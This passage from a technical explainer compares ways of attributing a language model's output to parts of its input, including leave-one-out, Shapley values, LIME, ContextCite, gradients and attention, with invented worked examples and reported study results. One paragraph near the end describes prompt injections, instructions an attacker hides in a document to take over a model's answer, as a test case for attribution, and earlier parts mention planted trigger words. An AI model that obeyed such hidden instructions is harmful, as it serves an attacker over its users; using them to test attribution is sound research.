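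Either ranking can be useful. The leave-one-out scores show which single deletion would cause the largest drop, but they don't divide the 14 points among the three units, because they add up to 22.

Redundancy and joint necessity can also occur together. A complaint might mention smoke and a child's bedroom, which together justify "urgent", and also an electric shock, which justifies it alone. Removing any one of the three details leaves a sufficient reason for "urgent", so all three can score zero. Those zero scores also hide the fact that the smoke and the bedroom justify "urgent" only in combination.

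### Prior knowledge

A model may give the same answer after the text is removed because it learned the fact in training. In an invented example, a customer asks a chatbot two questions, and the chatbot answers from a manual.

| Question | Sentence removed | Probability of the answer before | After | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At what temperature does water boil at sea level? | "Water boils at 100 °C at sea level." | 0.99 | 0.97 | +0.020 |
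| How long is the warranty? | "The warranty lasts 27 months." | 0.96 | 0.02 | +3.871 |
| How long is the warranty? | "The heater comes in white." | 0.96 | 0.95 | +0.010 |

The sentence about water states the answer, but it scores almost as low as the irrelevant sentence about the colour. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* describes this as a difference between two meanings of "contribute". A passage can contribute as text, by changing the output, or it can contribute the knowledge that supports the answer. Leave-one-out measures only the change in output.

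The same paper compares models before and after extra training on material that overlaps with the passages in the prompt. For Llama 3 8B, the rankings before and after this training overlapped by only 0.36 to 0.43 across four attribution methods, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. A method that approximates leave-one-out scored 0.36.

The paper treats this instability as a fault because a passage supports an answer equally well whether or not the model has already learned that answer. The criticism is fair if the scores are meant to identify supporting evidence. If they are meant to measure what the output depends on, some of the change may be correct, because a model that has learned a fact may need the passage less.

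In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) used a more direct test of where an answer comes from. They replaced a value in the retrieved passages, such as a year, with a false one and asked the question again. They counted the claim as coming from memory if the model repeated the original value, and from the passages if it reported the false one.

Across six open models, 1.2 to 15.7% of the claims came from memory. Within one family of models, the rate rose from 1.2% for the smallest to 13.3% for the largest. In the four largest models, 89 to 100% of the claims from memory still had a citation. The rates depend on how implausible the false value is. For one model, the rate was 4.6% when the false year was 2 to 5 years off and 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years off.

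Leave-one-out was poor at telling the two kinds of claim apart, scoring 0.541 to 0.667 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Abbas and colleagues think this is because deleting a passage weakens the support for every possible answer, whereas a false value makes the passage conflict with the model's memory, so the output has to follow one or the other.

But a model can know a fact and still take its answer from the passage. One model could produce the original value without any passages for 220 of the claims, yet it followed the altered passage for 191 of them. A low leave-one-out score on a well-known fact is therefore weak evidence that the model ignored the passage.

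### What larger units can fix

Removing a larger unit also removes any repetition inside it. If a complaint mentions smoke twice in one paragraph, removing that paragraph shows the joint effect of both mentions. If the mentions are in two paragraphs, removing either one leaves the other to support the answer, so both can score near zero. Even very large units may not help. In the masking experiment by Yuan and colleagues, 56 of the 59 facts with copies had a copy on another page, so scoring whole pages would have run into the same problem.

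Deleting terms avoids this problem only when the repetition uses the same words. If one sentence mentions smoke and another mentions fumes, deleting "smoke" leaves "fumes" in place. Of the 30 test questions with copies in Yuan and colleagues' benchmark sample, 16 had a copy in a different form, typically a sentence that restated a value from a chart.

Larger units also help with joint necessity if they contain all the parts that work together. A paragraph with both "velvet" and "cobalt" gets the 0.97 only once, but if the code words are in different paragraphs, each paragraph gets the full 0.97.

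No unit size solves the problem of prior knowledge. Even removing the whole document leaves what the model learned in training.

### Finding the failure with one extra run

Before trying a method that needs a lot of compute, an analyst can remove the whole document, keep the prompt, and compare the effect with the sum of the document's leave-one-out scores.

- If the scores add up to much less than the effect of removing the document, some evidence is probably redundant.
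- If they add up to much more, some units probably need each other.
- If the answer is almost as probable without the document, the model either knows it or can guess it from the prompt.

Suppose the scores for the seven sentences of the heater complaint total +0.09, but removing the whole complaint lowers the probability of "urgent" from 0.80 to 0.10. The score for the whole complaint is +2.079, so the sentence scores leave out nearly all of its effect. A close match between the total and the whole-complaint score is less informative, because redundancy among some sentences can offset joint necessity among others.

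### Testing what a unit achieves alone

Redundant units can look irrelevant when removed, but each is enough by itself. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, make use of this in a method for explaining the actions of AI agents. In one of their examples, a customer asks about a late delivery and the agent issues a refund, influenced by a stored memory that refunds had earned high ratings. To find the sentences responsible for an action, they take each sentence's leave-one-out score, called the removal score below, and add a second score:

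keep-only score = log p(action | the sentence alone) − log p(action | full record)

The full record here runs up to and including the step that contains the sentence. Its log-probability cancels out in the sum, which leaves

combined score = log p(action | the sentence alone) − log p(action | record without the sentence)

The table shows these scores for sentences in a complaint, with the shop's prompt kept in every run. In this made-up example, the probability of "urgent" is 0.80 with the full complaint and 0.05 with no complaint.

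| Role of the sentence | Probability without it | Probability with it alone | Removal | Keep-only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only evidence | 0.05 | 0.80 | +2.773 | 0 | +2.773 |
| One of two redundant sentences | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One of two sentences that need each other | 0.05 | 0.05 | +2.773 | −2.773 | 0 |
| Irrelevant | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0 | −2.773 | −2.773 |

The combined score ranks a redundant sentence above an irrelevant one, which leave-one-out can't do. But it gives zero both to redundant sentences and to sentences that only help together, so it's better to report the score's two parts separately. The test also needs a run with no document, because if the model can answer without it, every sentence can score zero in all three columns, even the relevant ones.

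Keeping only one unit creates a much stranger input than removing one. The single word "smoke" barely reads as a complaint, and "It started an hour ago" means little without the sentence before it. The test therefore suits sentences and paragraphs better than words. Qian and colleagues keep only the sentence itself, without a prompt.

### Removing pairs and groups

To measure how two units interact, take the score for removing both and subtract the sum of the scores for removing each alone. A positive surplus suggests that the units are redundant, and a negative one suggests that both are necessary. For two redundant agents worth 14 points, the surplus is 14 − (0 + 0) = +14. For "velvet" and "cobalt", it is 0.97 − (0.97 + 0.97) = −0.97.

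Delaunay tried a pair test of this kind on the planted triggers. The test identified the rule in 79% of the cases with two redundant triggers, but in only 4% of those with three. The drop is expected, because removing two of three redundant triggers leaves the third in place, so the pair seems to have no effect. Switching the measurement to log-odds raised the result for two triggers to 89% but made no difference for three.

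| Test | Extra runs for *n* units | 7 sentences | 70 terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the whole document | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Remove all copies of one fact | 1 per fact | 1 | 1 |
| Remove one suspected unit, then each of the others with it | *n* − 1 | 6 | 69 |
| Keep only one unit | *n* | 7 | 70 |
| Remove every pair | *n*(*n* − 1)/2 | 21 | 2,415 |
| Remove every group of three | *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 | 35 | 54,740 |

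Testing every pair is practical for seven sentences but not for 70 terms. Redundant units have low leave-one-out scores, so pairing only the high-scoring units would miss them. The analyst can instead start with a unit that looks important but scores near zero. If "smoke" is such a term, the analyst can leave it out and then remove each of the other 69 terms in turn. If a term such as "fumes" now scores high, it was probably preserving the answer when only "smoke" was missing. Like the pair test, this method fails when three terms are redundant with one another, because the third preserves the answer after the other two are removed.

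Removing all copies of a fact together takes only one run, but the analyst must find the copies first. Yuan and colleagues automated the search. A model summarised the fact in one sentence, a search found passages with the same figures or similar wording, and the model checked whether each passage stated the same fact. When they hid the passages the model accepted, 32 to 38% of the answers stayed correct, compared with 76 to 86% when they hid only the listed evidence. When they hid every copy marked in their annotations, 20 to 24% stayed correct.

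A simpler rule hid every block of text with a matching number or phrase. This lowered the share of correct answers to between 8 and 21%, but it hid three times as much of the document, and only about a quarter of the additional blocks were known copies. A number such as "41%" can appear in many places with different meanings. For a short document, reading it and marking the copies by hand is probably the safest option.

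Another approach is to add parts instead of removing them. Qian and colleagues use it to find important steps in an agent's record before scoring individual sentences. They reveal the record one step at a time and measure how much each step raises the log-probability of the final action. This takes about as many runs as leave-one-out, and the gains always add up to the total change. But the credit each part gets depends on the order in which parts are added. If the three identical agents join the team one by one, the first gets all 14 points and the others get 0. Averaging over every possible order gives each agent its Shapley value, 14/3 points.

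### Is zero the right answer?

Leave-one-out is arguably correct when it gives a redundant unit a score of zero, because it tests whether the answer needs that unit while everything else is present, and the answer doesn't. Yuan and colleagues accept this argument for a single region of a document, but they separate it from two other questions. The first is whether the answer depends on the fact the region contains, which can be tested only by hiding every copy of that fact. The second is which copy the model read, which no pattern of hiding can settle.

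If ten sentences each have a leave-one-out score of zero, it's safe to delete any one of them, but it may not be safe to delete all ten, because they could include every copy of a fact the answer depends on. A developer who uses these scores to shorten a prompt should remove one sentence at a time and recalculate the scores after each deletion.

Automated systems can make the same mistake. A method called EVICT hides the part of a document that a model cites and withholds the answer if it stays the same, on the assumption that the model didn't use the document. Yuan and colleagues calculated that if one of their models always cited the evidence listed in the benchmark, EVICT would withhold about 86% of the model's correct answers when the document contained another copy of the fact, compared with about 16% when it didn't.

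When the model already knows the answer, a score of zero correctly indicates that it could have answered without the passage. But a reader who wants to check the answer still needs the passage, and a system that discards low-scoring text could throw away the best evidence. Zero scores are also a poor basis for dividing credit. In the example of the three identical agents, each would get no credit for an answer that scored 14 points.

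It's therefore safer to report that "removing this sentence alone did not change the answer" than to say the model didn't use the sentence.

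## Methods that remove many parts at once, and what they cost

In the complaint where an electric shock alone justifies "urgent", and smoke and a child's bedroom together also justify it, leave-one-out attribution gives all three details a score of zero. LIME, Shapley values and ContextCite give them credit by running the model on versions of the text with several parts missing. This usually takes more runs than leave-one-out on a short text, but can take fewer on a long one.

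### Eight versions of one complaint

Each of the three details can be present or absent, so the complaint has eight versions. The table gives made-up log-odds of "urgent" against "routine". A value of +3 means the probability of "urgent" is about 0.95, and −3 means it is about 0.05.

| Details present | Log-odds of "urgent" |
|---|---|
| None | −3 |
| Smoke only | −3 |
| Bedroom only | −3 |
| Smoke and bedroom | +3 |
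| Shock, with or without the others (four versions) | +3 |

Leave-one-out uses only the full complaint and the three versions with one detail missing. All four have log-odds of +3, so every score is zero. The other methods also use the versions with two or three details missing.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. To calculate them for a text, start with nothing, add the parts back one at a time, credit each part with the change in the target when it arrives, and average over every possible order. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) gives the formula, written here with *v* for the target when the model sees only the listed units:

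Shapley value of unit *i* = (1 / *n*!) × Σ [*v*(units before *i*, plus *i*) − *v*(units before *i*)]

The sum runs over all *n*! orders of the *n* units. Three details have six orders:

| Order of arrival | Detail that raises the log-odds from −3 to +3 |
|---|---|
| Shock, smoke, bedroom | Shock |
| Shock, bedroom, smoke | Shock |
| Smoke, shock, bedroom | Shock |
| Bedroom, shock, smoke | Shock |
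| Smoke, bedroom, shock | Bedroom |
| Bedroom, smoke, shock | Smoke |

The shock adds 6 points in four of the six orders, so its Shapley value is 4. The smoke and the bedroom each add 6 points in one order, so each has a value of 1. The values add up to 6, the difference in points between the full complaint and the empty one. Shapley values always add up to this difference, which makes them a natural way to divide credit.

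These methods don't show how the parts work together. Delaunay points out that two sentences get half the credit each whether either one alone is enough for the answer or both are needed. Telling these cases apart requires testing the two sentences as a pair.

Fifteen sentences can be ordered in about 1.3 trillion ways, but many of these orders produce the same versions of the text. The exact calculation needs one run per version, or 2¹⁵ = 32,768 runs, and each additional sentence doubles that number.

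KernelSHAP estimates the values from a sample of versions. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that one can get Shapley values by fitting a linear surrogate, a simple weighted sum, to the model's outputs, provided that each version counts by the right amount:

weight of a version with *k* of *n* units present = (*n* − 1) / [C(*n*, *k*) × *k* × (*n* − *k*)]

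C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* units from *n*. The formula divides by zero for the full and the empty text, so the surrogate has to match the model exactly on those two. For the complaint, the other six versions each have a weight of 1/3, and the fit gives 4, 1 and 1 again. With 15 sentences, a version missing one sentence has 1,716 times the weight of a version missing seven, although there are many more versions missing seven.

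Lundberg and Lee found that fitting all the values together takes fewer runs than estimating each unit's value separately. Fitting them together is more efficient because every run provides information about every unit.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME to explain a single prediction of any classifier. It works as follows:

1. Make random versions of the text, each with some words or sentences missing.
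2. Run the model on each version and record the target.
3. Give each version a weight that depends on how close it is to the original, usually exp(−distance² / σ²). A smaller σ makes the weight fall faster as more text disappears.
4. Fit a linear surrogate that is most accurate where the weights are highest. The coefficient for each unit is its score.

For the complaint, suppose each missing detail divides a version's weight by three. The full text then has a weight of 1, versions missing one detail 1/3, versions missing two 1/9, and the empty text 1/27. Fitting the surrogate to all eight versions gives about 2.63 for the shock and 1.13 each for the smoke and the bedroom. Different weights would give different scores, and no theory determines which weights are correct.

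LIME's scores also depend on which versions the program happens to draw. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns against taking a single LIME explanation at face value because of this and other sources of uncertainty.

### ContextCite

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, designed their method for models that answer a question from a long text. It traces one statement in the answer back to the sentences that led the model to write it:

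1. Generate the answer once and choose a statement in it.
2. Split the text into sentences and toss a fair coin for each one to decide whether it stays. Keep the question.
3. Compute the probability of the original statement given what is left, and convert it to log-odds.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 between 32 and 256 times.
5. Fit a linear surrogate with LASSO, which adds a penalty for every non-zero weight, and use the weights as scores.

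LASSO chooses the weights that minimise

average squared error + λ × (|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*w*ₙ|)

The penalty sets small weights to exactly zero. This suits the task if only a few sentences affect the statement, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues found is often the case. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences because only two mattered much. In theory, the number of runs needed is roughly proportional to the number of sentences that matter times the logarithm of the total number of sentences.

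For the complaint, fitting all eight versions with equal weight gives 4.5 for the shock and 1.5 each for the smoke and the bedroom. The penalty would pull these numbers slightly towards zero.

### Why the scores differ

All four methods can be described as averages of the effect of removing a detail. They differ in how much of the remaining text is present when the detail is removed.

| Method | Shock | Smoke | Bedroom | Chance that each other detail is present |
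|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| LIME, with the weights above | 2.63 | 1.13 | 1.13 | 75% |
| ContextCite, before the penalty | 4.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 50% |
| Shapley values | 4 | 1 | 1 | Averaged evenly from 0 to 100% |

If each detail changed the log-odds by the same amount regardless of which other details were present, all four methods would give the same scores. The scores differ only when details are redundant or jointly necessary.

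Leave-one-out measures the effect of deleting one part and keeping the rest. LIME estimates how much a part matters in texts that resemble the original, and ContextCite estimates how much it matters when about half of the text is gone. Shapley values divide the whole text's effect among its parts, so the shock can have a Shapley value of 4 even though deleting it alone doesn't change the log-odds.

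A medical note in Delaunay's study shows the same difference with a real model. The note describes a woman who "presents to the emergency department" and has been "seizing continuously", with very low blood pressure. Deleting "emergency" lowered the model's probability that she needed immediate care by only 0.03, but KernelSHAP gave the word a score of 0.22, almost as much as "seizing" (0.27). "Emergency" probably affects the prediction strongly when most of the note is missing, but very little when the model can also see the description of the seizure. Someone who wants to know why the model judged this note urgent may find the leave-one-out score more useful.

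Averaging over versions of the text with about half the sentences removed doesn't solve every case of redundancy. Suppose six sentences state the same fact, and any one of them is enough to raise the log-odds by 6 points. Each sentence gets a leave-one-out score of 0 and a Shapley value of 1. Its ContextCite score is only about 0.19, because a sentence matters only when the other five are all removed, which happens in one of 32 random versions on average. With a budget of 32 runs, there is a good chance that every version contains the fact. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also expect their surrogate to fail when many sources repeat the same information.

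They describe another failure that also affects leave-one-out. A model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The age follows from the first sentence of the answer, and both methods keep that sentence in place when they score the second. The source that gave the birth year can therefore score close to zero for the age. Scoring the two sentences together avoids this.

### What 15 sentences cost

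There is no standard sampling budget. Delaunay used up to 512 altered inputs for KernelSHAP. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* allowed up to 1,000 for LIME and used all 1,000 for its prompts of about 15 sentences.

Comparing the number of runs overstates the difference in cost, because runs with half the text missing are shorter. Suppose the shop's prompt and the complaint come to 400 tokens. Each leave-one-out run processes nearly all of them, while runs of the other methods process about 200 on average. The last column uses an invented price of $1 per million input tokens.

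| Method | Runs for 15 sentences | Tokens read | Cost for 10,000 complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 16 | 6,000 | $60 |
| ContextCite, smallest budget | 32 | 6,400 | $64 |
| ContextCite, largest budget | 256 | 51,200 | $512 |
| KernelSHAP | 512 | 102,400 | $1,024 |
| LIME | 1,000 | 200,000 | $2,000 |
| Exact Shapley values | 32,768 | 6,553,600 | $65,536 |

ContextCite with 32 runs costs almost the same as leave-one-out here, although it takes twice as many runs. KernelSHAP costs about 17 times as much, but that is still only about ten cents for a single complaint. Waiting time and the quality of the scores may therefore matter more than the price.

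The table treats the prompt's eight sentences as removable, so half of the sampling methods' random versions lack the rule about smoke, fire and electric shocks, and half lack the instruction to answer in one word. Those runs measure the complaint's effect under a prompt that no longer describes the task. It is safer to keep the whole prompt, as ContextCite keeps the question, and sample only from the complaint. With seven sentences, the complaint has only 128 versions, so the shop could calculate exact Shapley values with fewer runs than KernelSHAP usually uses.

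The time depends far more on whether the model has to write a new answer in each run. By Delaunay's estimates, 512 altered inputs take 1.3 to 3.2 seconds on fast models that choose from a fixed list of options in a single pass, about 15 seconds when a text-generating model returns the probabilities of one token, and 4 to 41 minutes when it writes out a structured answer or its reasoning. The shortest times look optimistic, because the fastest model peaked at 40 requests per second in the same study. At that rate, 512 inputs would take at least 7 seconds, even if the program skipped duplicates, which Delaunay puts at no more than 45% of the inputs. There is still a gap between seconds and minutes, which is a good reason to score the original answer instead of generating new ones.

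### Why the ranking changes with more units

Leave-one-out needs one more run for every additional unit. The sampling methods have a budget that the analyst sets.

| Units | Leave-one-out | ContextCite | KernelSHAP | Exact Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 sentences of the complaint | 8 | 32 to 128 | 128 | 128 |
| 15 sentences | 16 | 32 to 256 | 512 | 32,768 |
| 78 units of the mixed split | 79 | 32 to 256 | 512 | 3 × 10²³ |
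| 310 words | 311 | 32 to 256 | 512 | 2 × 10⁹³ |

Leave-one-out over *n* units processes about as many tokens as a sampling method with 2*n* runs. It therefore processes more tokens than ContextCite above around 16 units when ContextCite uses its smallest number of runs (32), and above around 128 units when it uses its largest (256). For the 310 words of the heater example, leave-one-out processes 124,000 tokens, more than twice as many as ContextCite with 256 runs and more than KernelSHAP with 512.

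Leave-one-out can need hundreds of runs even when it removes whole sentences, because documents of a few hundred sentences are common. The Wikipedia articles that Cohen-Wang and colleagues took from TyDi QA, a set of questions, averaged 166 sentences. The longest had 872, so leave-one-out would need 873 runs for it.

Using the same number of runs for words as for sentences doesn't guarantee equally good scores. KernelSHAP would have to estimate 310 word scores from 512 runs, which is too few to average out much of the error. ContextCite relies on most scores being zero, which is less plausible for words. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried it on words in a reading-comprehension dataset. It still matched or beat the other methods they tested, but it predicted the effects of random removals less accurately than it had for sentences. They suggest that a statement may depend on many words at once,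 and that words depend on each other more than sentences do. They also warn that words may need more runs.

Sampling introduces random error, which leave-one-out avoids when the model is deterministic. Delaunay ranked the words of ten inputs with 128, 256 and 512 altered versions and compared each ranking with one from 1,024. On questions with three options, the correlation rose from 0.668 with 128 versions to 0.842 with 512 for KernelSHAP, and from 0.621 to 0.793 for LIME. Even with 512 versions, the ranking depended partly on which versions were sampled, and the ranking from 1,024 has some sampling error too.

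Shapley values for generated text used to take too long to compute to be practical. *TextGenSHAP* (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, 2024) reports that token-level values for T5-XXL, an older model, took 20.3 hours, and cuts this to 1.10 hours. The method scores passages first, then examines sentences and words only in the passages that matter. It also uses answers from earlier runs as guesses for later ones, because the model can check a guess faster than it can write an answer from scratch.

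### Does the extra cost buy better scores?

Delaunay's November 2026 study includes a direct comparison on ordinary text. It scored the words of 100 inputs with a small 0.8-billion-parameter model. Some inputs asked whether one sentence follows from another, and the rest were synthetic medical notes whose urgency the model had to judge. The model answered each question both by choosing among three options and by giving a yes-or-no probability. The table shows comprehensiveness, the average fall in the answer's probability after the top-ranked words are removed, so higher is better.

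| Task | Leave-one-out | LIME | KernelSHAP | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, three options | 0.591 | 0.663 | 0.658 | 0.195 |
| Sentence pairs, yes or no | 0.466 | 0.569 | 0.563 | 0.156 |
| Medical notes, three options | 0.433 | 0.464 | 0.453 | 0.056 |
| Medical notes, yes or no | 0.382 | 0.455 | 0.422 | 0.052 |

Leave-one-out came last of the three methods on every task, but it was much closer to the others than to a random ranking. On sentence pairs with three options, it achieved 85% of LIME's improvement over random.

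Results on the other measures are more mixed. On sentence pairs, leave-one-out beat LIME on sufficiency, which tests whether the top-ranked words alone preserve the answer (0.277 against 0.289 with three options, where lower is better). It also had the best insertion curves on that dataset, meaning that adding words back in its order restored the answer fastest. On medical notes, its sufficiency score was clearly worse than KernelSHAP's (0.059 against −0.065). A negative value means the selected words made the model more confident than the whole note did.

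In the sentence pairs, leave-one-out agreed best with the words that people had marked as evidence. With three options, 59.1% of its top-ranked words were marked, compared with 57.5% for LIME, 56.5% for KernelSHAP and 21.6% for a random ranking. The program that wrote the medical notes recorded which sentences contained the warning signs. Those sentences contained 55 to 56% of leave-one-out's top words, 50 to 52% of LIME's and about 48 to 49% of KernelSHAP's. Both comparisons measure plausibility rather than faithfulness. Delaunay thinks leave-one-out did better on the medical notes because most of them contain only one or two warning signs, so deleting a key term has a direct effect, while Shapley values spread credit over the words around it.

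Deleting words gave better comprehensiveness than replacing them with a mask symbol. With three options on sentence pairs, switching from deletion to masking lowered KernelSHAP's score from 0.658 to 0.584 and leave-one-out's from 0.591 to 0.526, but raised the random ranking's from 0.195 to 0.297. Masking therefore made it harder to distinguish a good ranking from a meaningless one. Splitting words into the model's own tokens created more parts to score for little or no gain, since comprehensiveness and sufficiency changed by less than 0.03.

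The comparison used one small model and short texts, so the gap could be different for a large model and a long document. The extra computation is easier to justify when redundancy is strong. In the tests with planted code words, KernelSHAP found every redundant trigger, while leave-one-out missed many.

### Methods that try to save runs

*Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (Pan, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that uses earlier results to choose each altered input. The method estimates every sentence's contribution and tracks how uncertain each estimate is. Before each run, it draws a plausible value for every sentence and keeps only the sentences whose values are positive. This concentrates the runs on sentences that seem promising, but still sometimes includes others in case their estimates are wrong.

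With 40 runs on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, removing the method's top sentence lowered the log-probability of the answer by 0.521, compared with 0.475 for SHAP's top sentence and 0.429 for ContextCite's. The main comparison doesn't include leave-one-out, which is a serious gap. HotpotQA inputs average 42 sentences by Cohen-Wang and colleagues' count, so leave-one-out would take only about 43 runs.

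Picov and Goru (2026), in *RoPE-LIME*, compare their method with leave-one-out. A closed model writes the answer once, and a smaller open model then computes how probable that answer is for each altered input. A LIME-style fit gives more weight to altered inputs whose internal representation is closer to the original's. They tested how well the top sentences matched the supporting facts that people had marked in HotpotQA, using the F1 score, where 1 is a perfect match.

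| Sentences in the input | Inputs | RoPE-LIME | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 96 | 0.927 | 0.848 |
| 4–5 | 100 | 0.652 | 0.476 |
| 6–8 | 99 | 0.546 | 0.302 |
| 9–11 | 99 | 0.455 | 0.272 |
| 12 or more | 24 | 0.694 | 0.298 |

The advantage is probably smaller than it looks. Picov and Goru tried many sampling settings and reported the best one for each group on the same inputs. In the last group, the next best setting scored only 0.476. The best settings also didn't always need fewer runs than leave-one-out. For 13 sentences, their formula gives about 35 runs if the logarithm is natural, while leave-one-out needs 14. The test also measures only plausibility.

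The energy-based surrogate, published in August 2026, is a small network that predicts which prompt sentences influenced a given sentence of the answer. Training it takes 20,000 answers from the target model, but each later explanation needs no further runs of that model. Its developers calculate that it breaks even with LIME, at 1,000 runs per prompt, after 20 prompts. Breaking even with leave-one-out, at 16 runs per prompt, would take 1,250 prompts.

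The surrogate's scores were also slightly worse than leave-one-out's. On biographies written by a Llama model, the developers measured how well a target sentence survived with only the selected prompt sentences, then subtracted how well it survived without them. The difference was 0.108 for the surrogate, 0.123 for leave-one-out and 0.149 for LIME with access to probabilities. However, the surrogate has the advantage of needing only the model's text, while leave-one-out and this version of LIME need probabilities.

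### Tests that favour the method they resemble

Most of these comparisons judge a method by removing parts of the input, which is also how the methods produce their scores. The three-detail complaint shows why it matters which parts are removed. For any set of parts, the sum of a method's scores is its prediction of the effect of removing them together.

| Details removed | Actual fall in log-odds | Leave-one-out | LIME | Shapley values | ContextCite |
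|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shock | 0 | 0 | 2.63 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Smoke and bedroom | 0 | 0 | 2.25 | 2 | 3 |
| Shock and smoke | 6 | 0 | 3.75 | 5 | 6 |
| All three | 6 | 0 | 4.88 | 6 | 7.5 |

Leave-one-out predicts the first row perfectly and the last one very badly, while Shapley values do the opposite. A researcher could make either method score better than the other by choosing how much to remove.

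Published tests have the same weakness. Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that ContextCite with 32 runs matched or beat leave-one-out across their datasets and models. One of their measures removes the top one, three or five sentences. They acknowledge that leave-one-out gives the best possible result when only one sentence is removed. The other measure checks how well the scores predict the effects of random removals, the same kind of data ContextCite's surrogate is trained on. ContextCite's success on that measure shows that the surrogate fits texts with about half their sentences removed, but a reader may care more about the full text.

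The target can also create a bias. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that ContextCite identified more influential sentences than KernelSHAP, especially with few runs, but Pan and colleagues found that SHAP did better than ContextCite at 40 runs. In Pan's experiment, SHAP's target was the log-probability of the answer and ContextCite's was the log-odds, and one of the main tests measured the fall in log-probability. That may explain part of the disagreement, although SHAP also did better at 40 runs on a test that compared the text of the answers.

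In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, a simple baseline that matches strings between the prompt and the answer scored 0.725 when the test used log-likelihood, compared with 0.124 for the trained surrogate. When the test instead used a second model to judge whether the new answer still supported the original sentence, string matching scored 0.060 and the surrogate scored 0.108. The paper considers the log-likelihood test circular, so it uses only the second test to compare the surrogate with methods that rely on probabilities or internal access.

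Agreement with leave-one-out is no better as a test of these methods. Leave-one-out gives the shock, the smoke and the bedroom scores of zero, so a method that also gave them zeros would be perfect by this test, and one that gave them 4, 1 and 1 would fail.

Prompt injections, like planted code words, allow a more independent test because the cause of the answer is known. They are instructions that an attacker hides in a document to take over the model's answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on 91 successful attacks of one type on Llama 3 8B, and it ranked the hidden instruction first in 90 of them. On two smaller sets of attacks on another model, it did so in 90% and 85% of cases. They didn't report leave-one-out results for the same attacks, but a single hidden instruction with a large effect should be an easy case for leave-one-out.

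Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest keeping a few altered inputs out of the fit and checking whether the scores predict the model's results on them. An analyst working on a particular text can choose inputs that match the decision at hand. If the shop plans to delete three rules from its prompt, the check should use prompts with three rules missing. Ten such prompts add only ten runs for each complaint. If the predictions are poor, the shop can ignore the scores and compare the results of those ten runs directly.

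## Methods that remove nothing: gradients, attention and asking the model

LIME, Shapley values and ContextCite all run the model on altered text, as leave-one-out attribution does. Gradients, attention weights and text similarity use only the original text, so they usually need much less compute. Asking the model which parts of the input mattered is the easiest method to set up. None of these four methods measures what happens when a part is removed, so their scores can at best predict it.

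### Gradients

A language model turns each token into a vector before processing it. The gradient is how fast the target would change if each number in that vector changed slightly. A common score multiplies the two:

score of token *i* = (vector of token *i*) · (gradient of the target for that vector)

The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. Suppose the vector for "smoke" had only two numbers, 2 and −1, and the log-odds of "urgent" rose by 0.3 per unit of the first and 0.1 per unit of the second. The score would be 2 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.5. The score estimates how far the log-odds would fall if the vector shrank to zero and the slope stayed constant.

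The slope usually changes. In Delaunay's medical note with two warning signs, removing one lowers the log-odds by 1.7 points and the probability from 0.989 to 0.943. At 0.989, the probability changes by only 0.011 per point of log-odds, so a gradient would predict a fall of about 0.018 instead of 0.046, even if it got the 1.7 points right. Using log-odds as the target avoids this error, but the network's layers also respond unevenly. Replacing a word's vector with zeros also differs from deleting the word, because the zeros still take up a position in the text, while deletion moves everything after it.

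Computing a gradient requires one ordinary run and one backward pass through the network. Together these take about as much computation as three runs, regardless of the number of tokens. Integrated gradients, a more careful version, averages the gradient at many points between an empty input and the real one. With 50 points, it takes about as much computation as 150 runs, nearly twice what leave-one-out needs for the mixed split of the heater complaint.

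Gradients also require the model's weights, so Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) could not include gradient methods in *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, their study of ChatGPT.

### Attention weights

At each layer, a model updates a token's vector by mixing in information from earlier tokens. The attention weights are the proportions of the mix:

weight on token *i* = exp(*q* · *kᵢ* / √*d*) / Σ exp(*q* · *kⱼ* / √*d*)

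Here *q* is a vector computed from the token being updated, each *k* is a vector computed from a token it can draw on, and *d* is the number of entries in each vector. The weights add up to 1. A model computes many sets of weights at every layer, and analysts typically average these sets to get one score per token. This takes one run of the model but requires access to its internals.

A large attention weight doesn't guarantee a large effect. The model multiplies each weight by a third vector, which holds the information it passes on, and if that vector is close to zero, a weight of 0.30 adds almost nothing. "Smoke" can also affect the output while getting little weight in the last layers, because an earlier layer may have copied the information about it into the full stop that follows, and the last layers can take it from there.

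Jiang and colleagues found that attention carries some information about the effect of removing a word. In a small Qwen model, words whose removal changed the next predicted word got 1.7 to 4.1 times the average attention, depending on the dataset, while other words got at most 0.75 times the average.

Their experiments on school maths problems also include a harsher test, in which they blanked parts of the prompt by setting the stored vectors to zero and had the model answer again. If a score finds the words an answer depends on, blanking the top-ranked ones should make the model's answers worse.

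| Accuracy on maths problems | Qwen-3.5-4B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing blanked | 72.3% | 86.5% |
| Top 5% of tokens by attention | 72.6% | 87.2% |
| The one word with the highest leave-one-out score | 44.2% | 67.9% |

Blanking the tokens with the most attention did not hurt these two models' performance, while blanking a single word chosen by leave-one-out hurt it a lot. Attention worked better on a larger model, Gemma-3-27B, where blanking the tokens with the most attention lowered accuracy from 91.6% to 76.1%.

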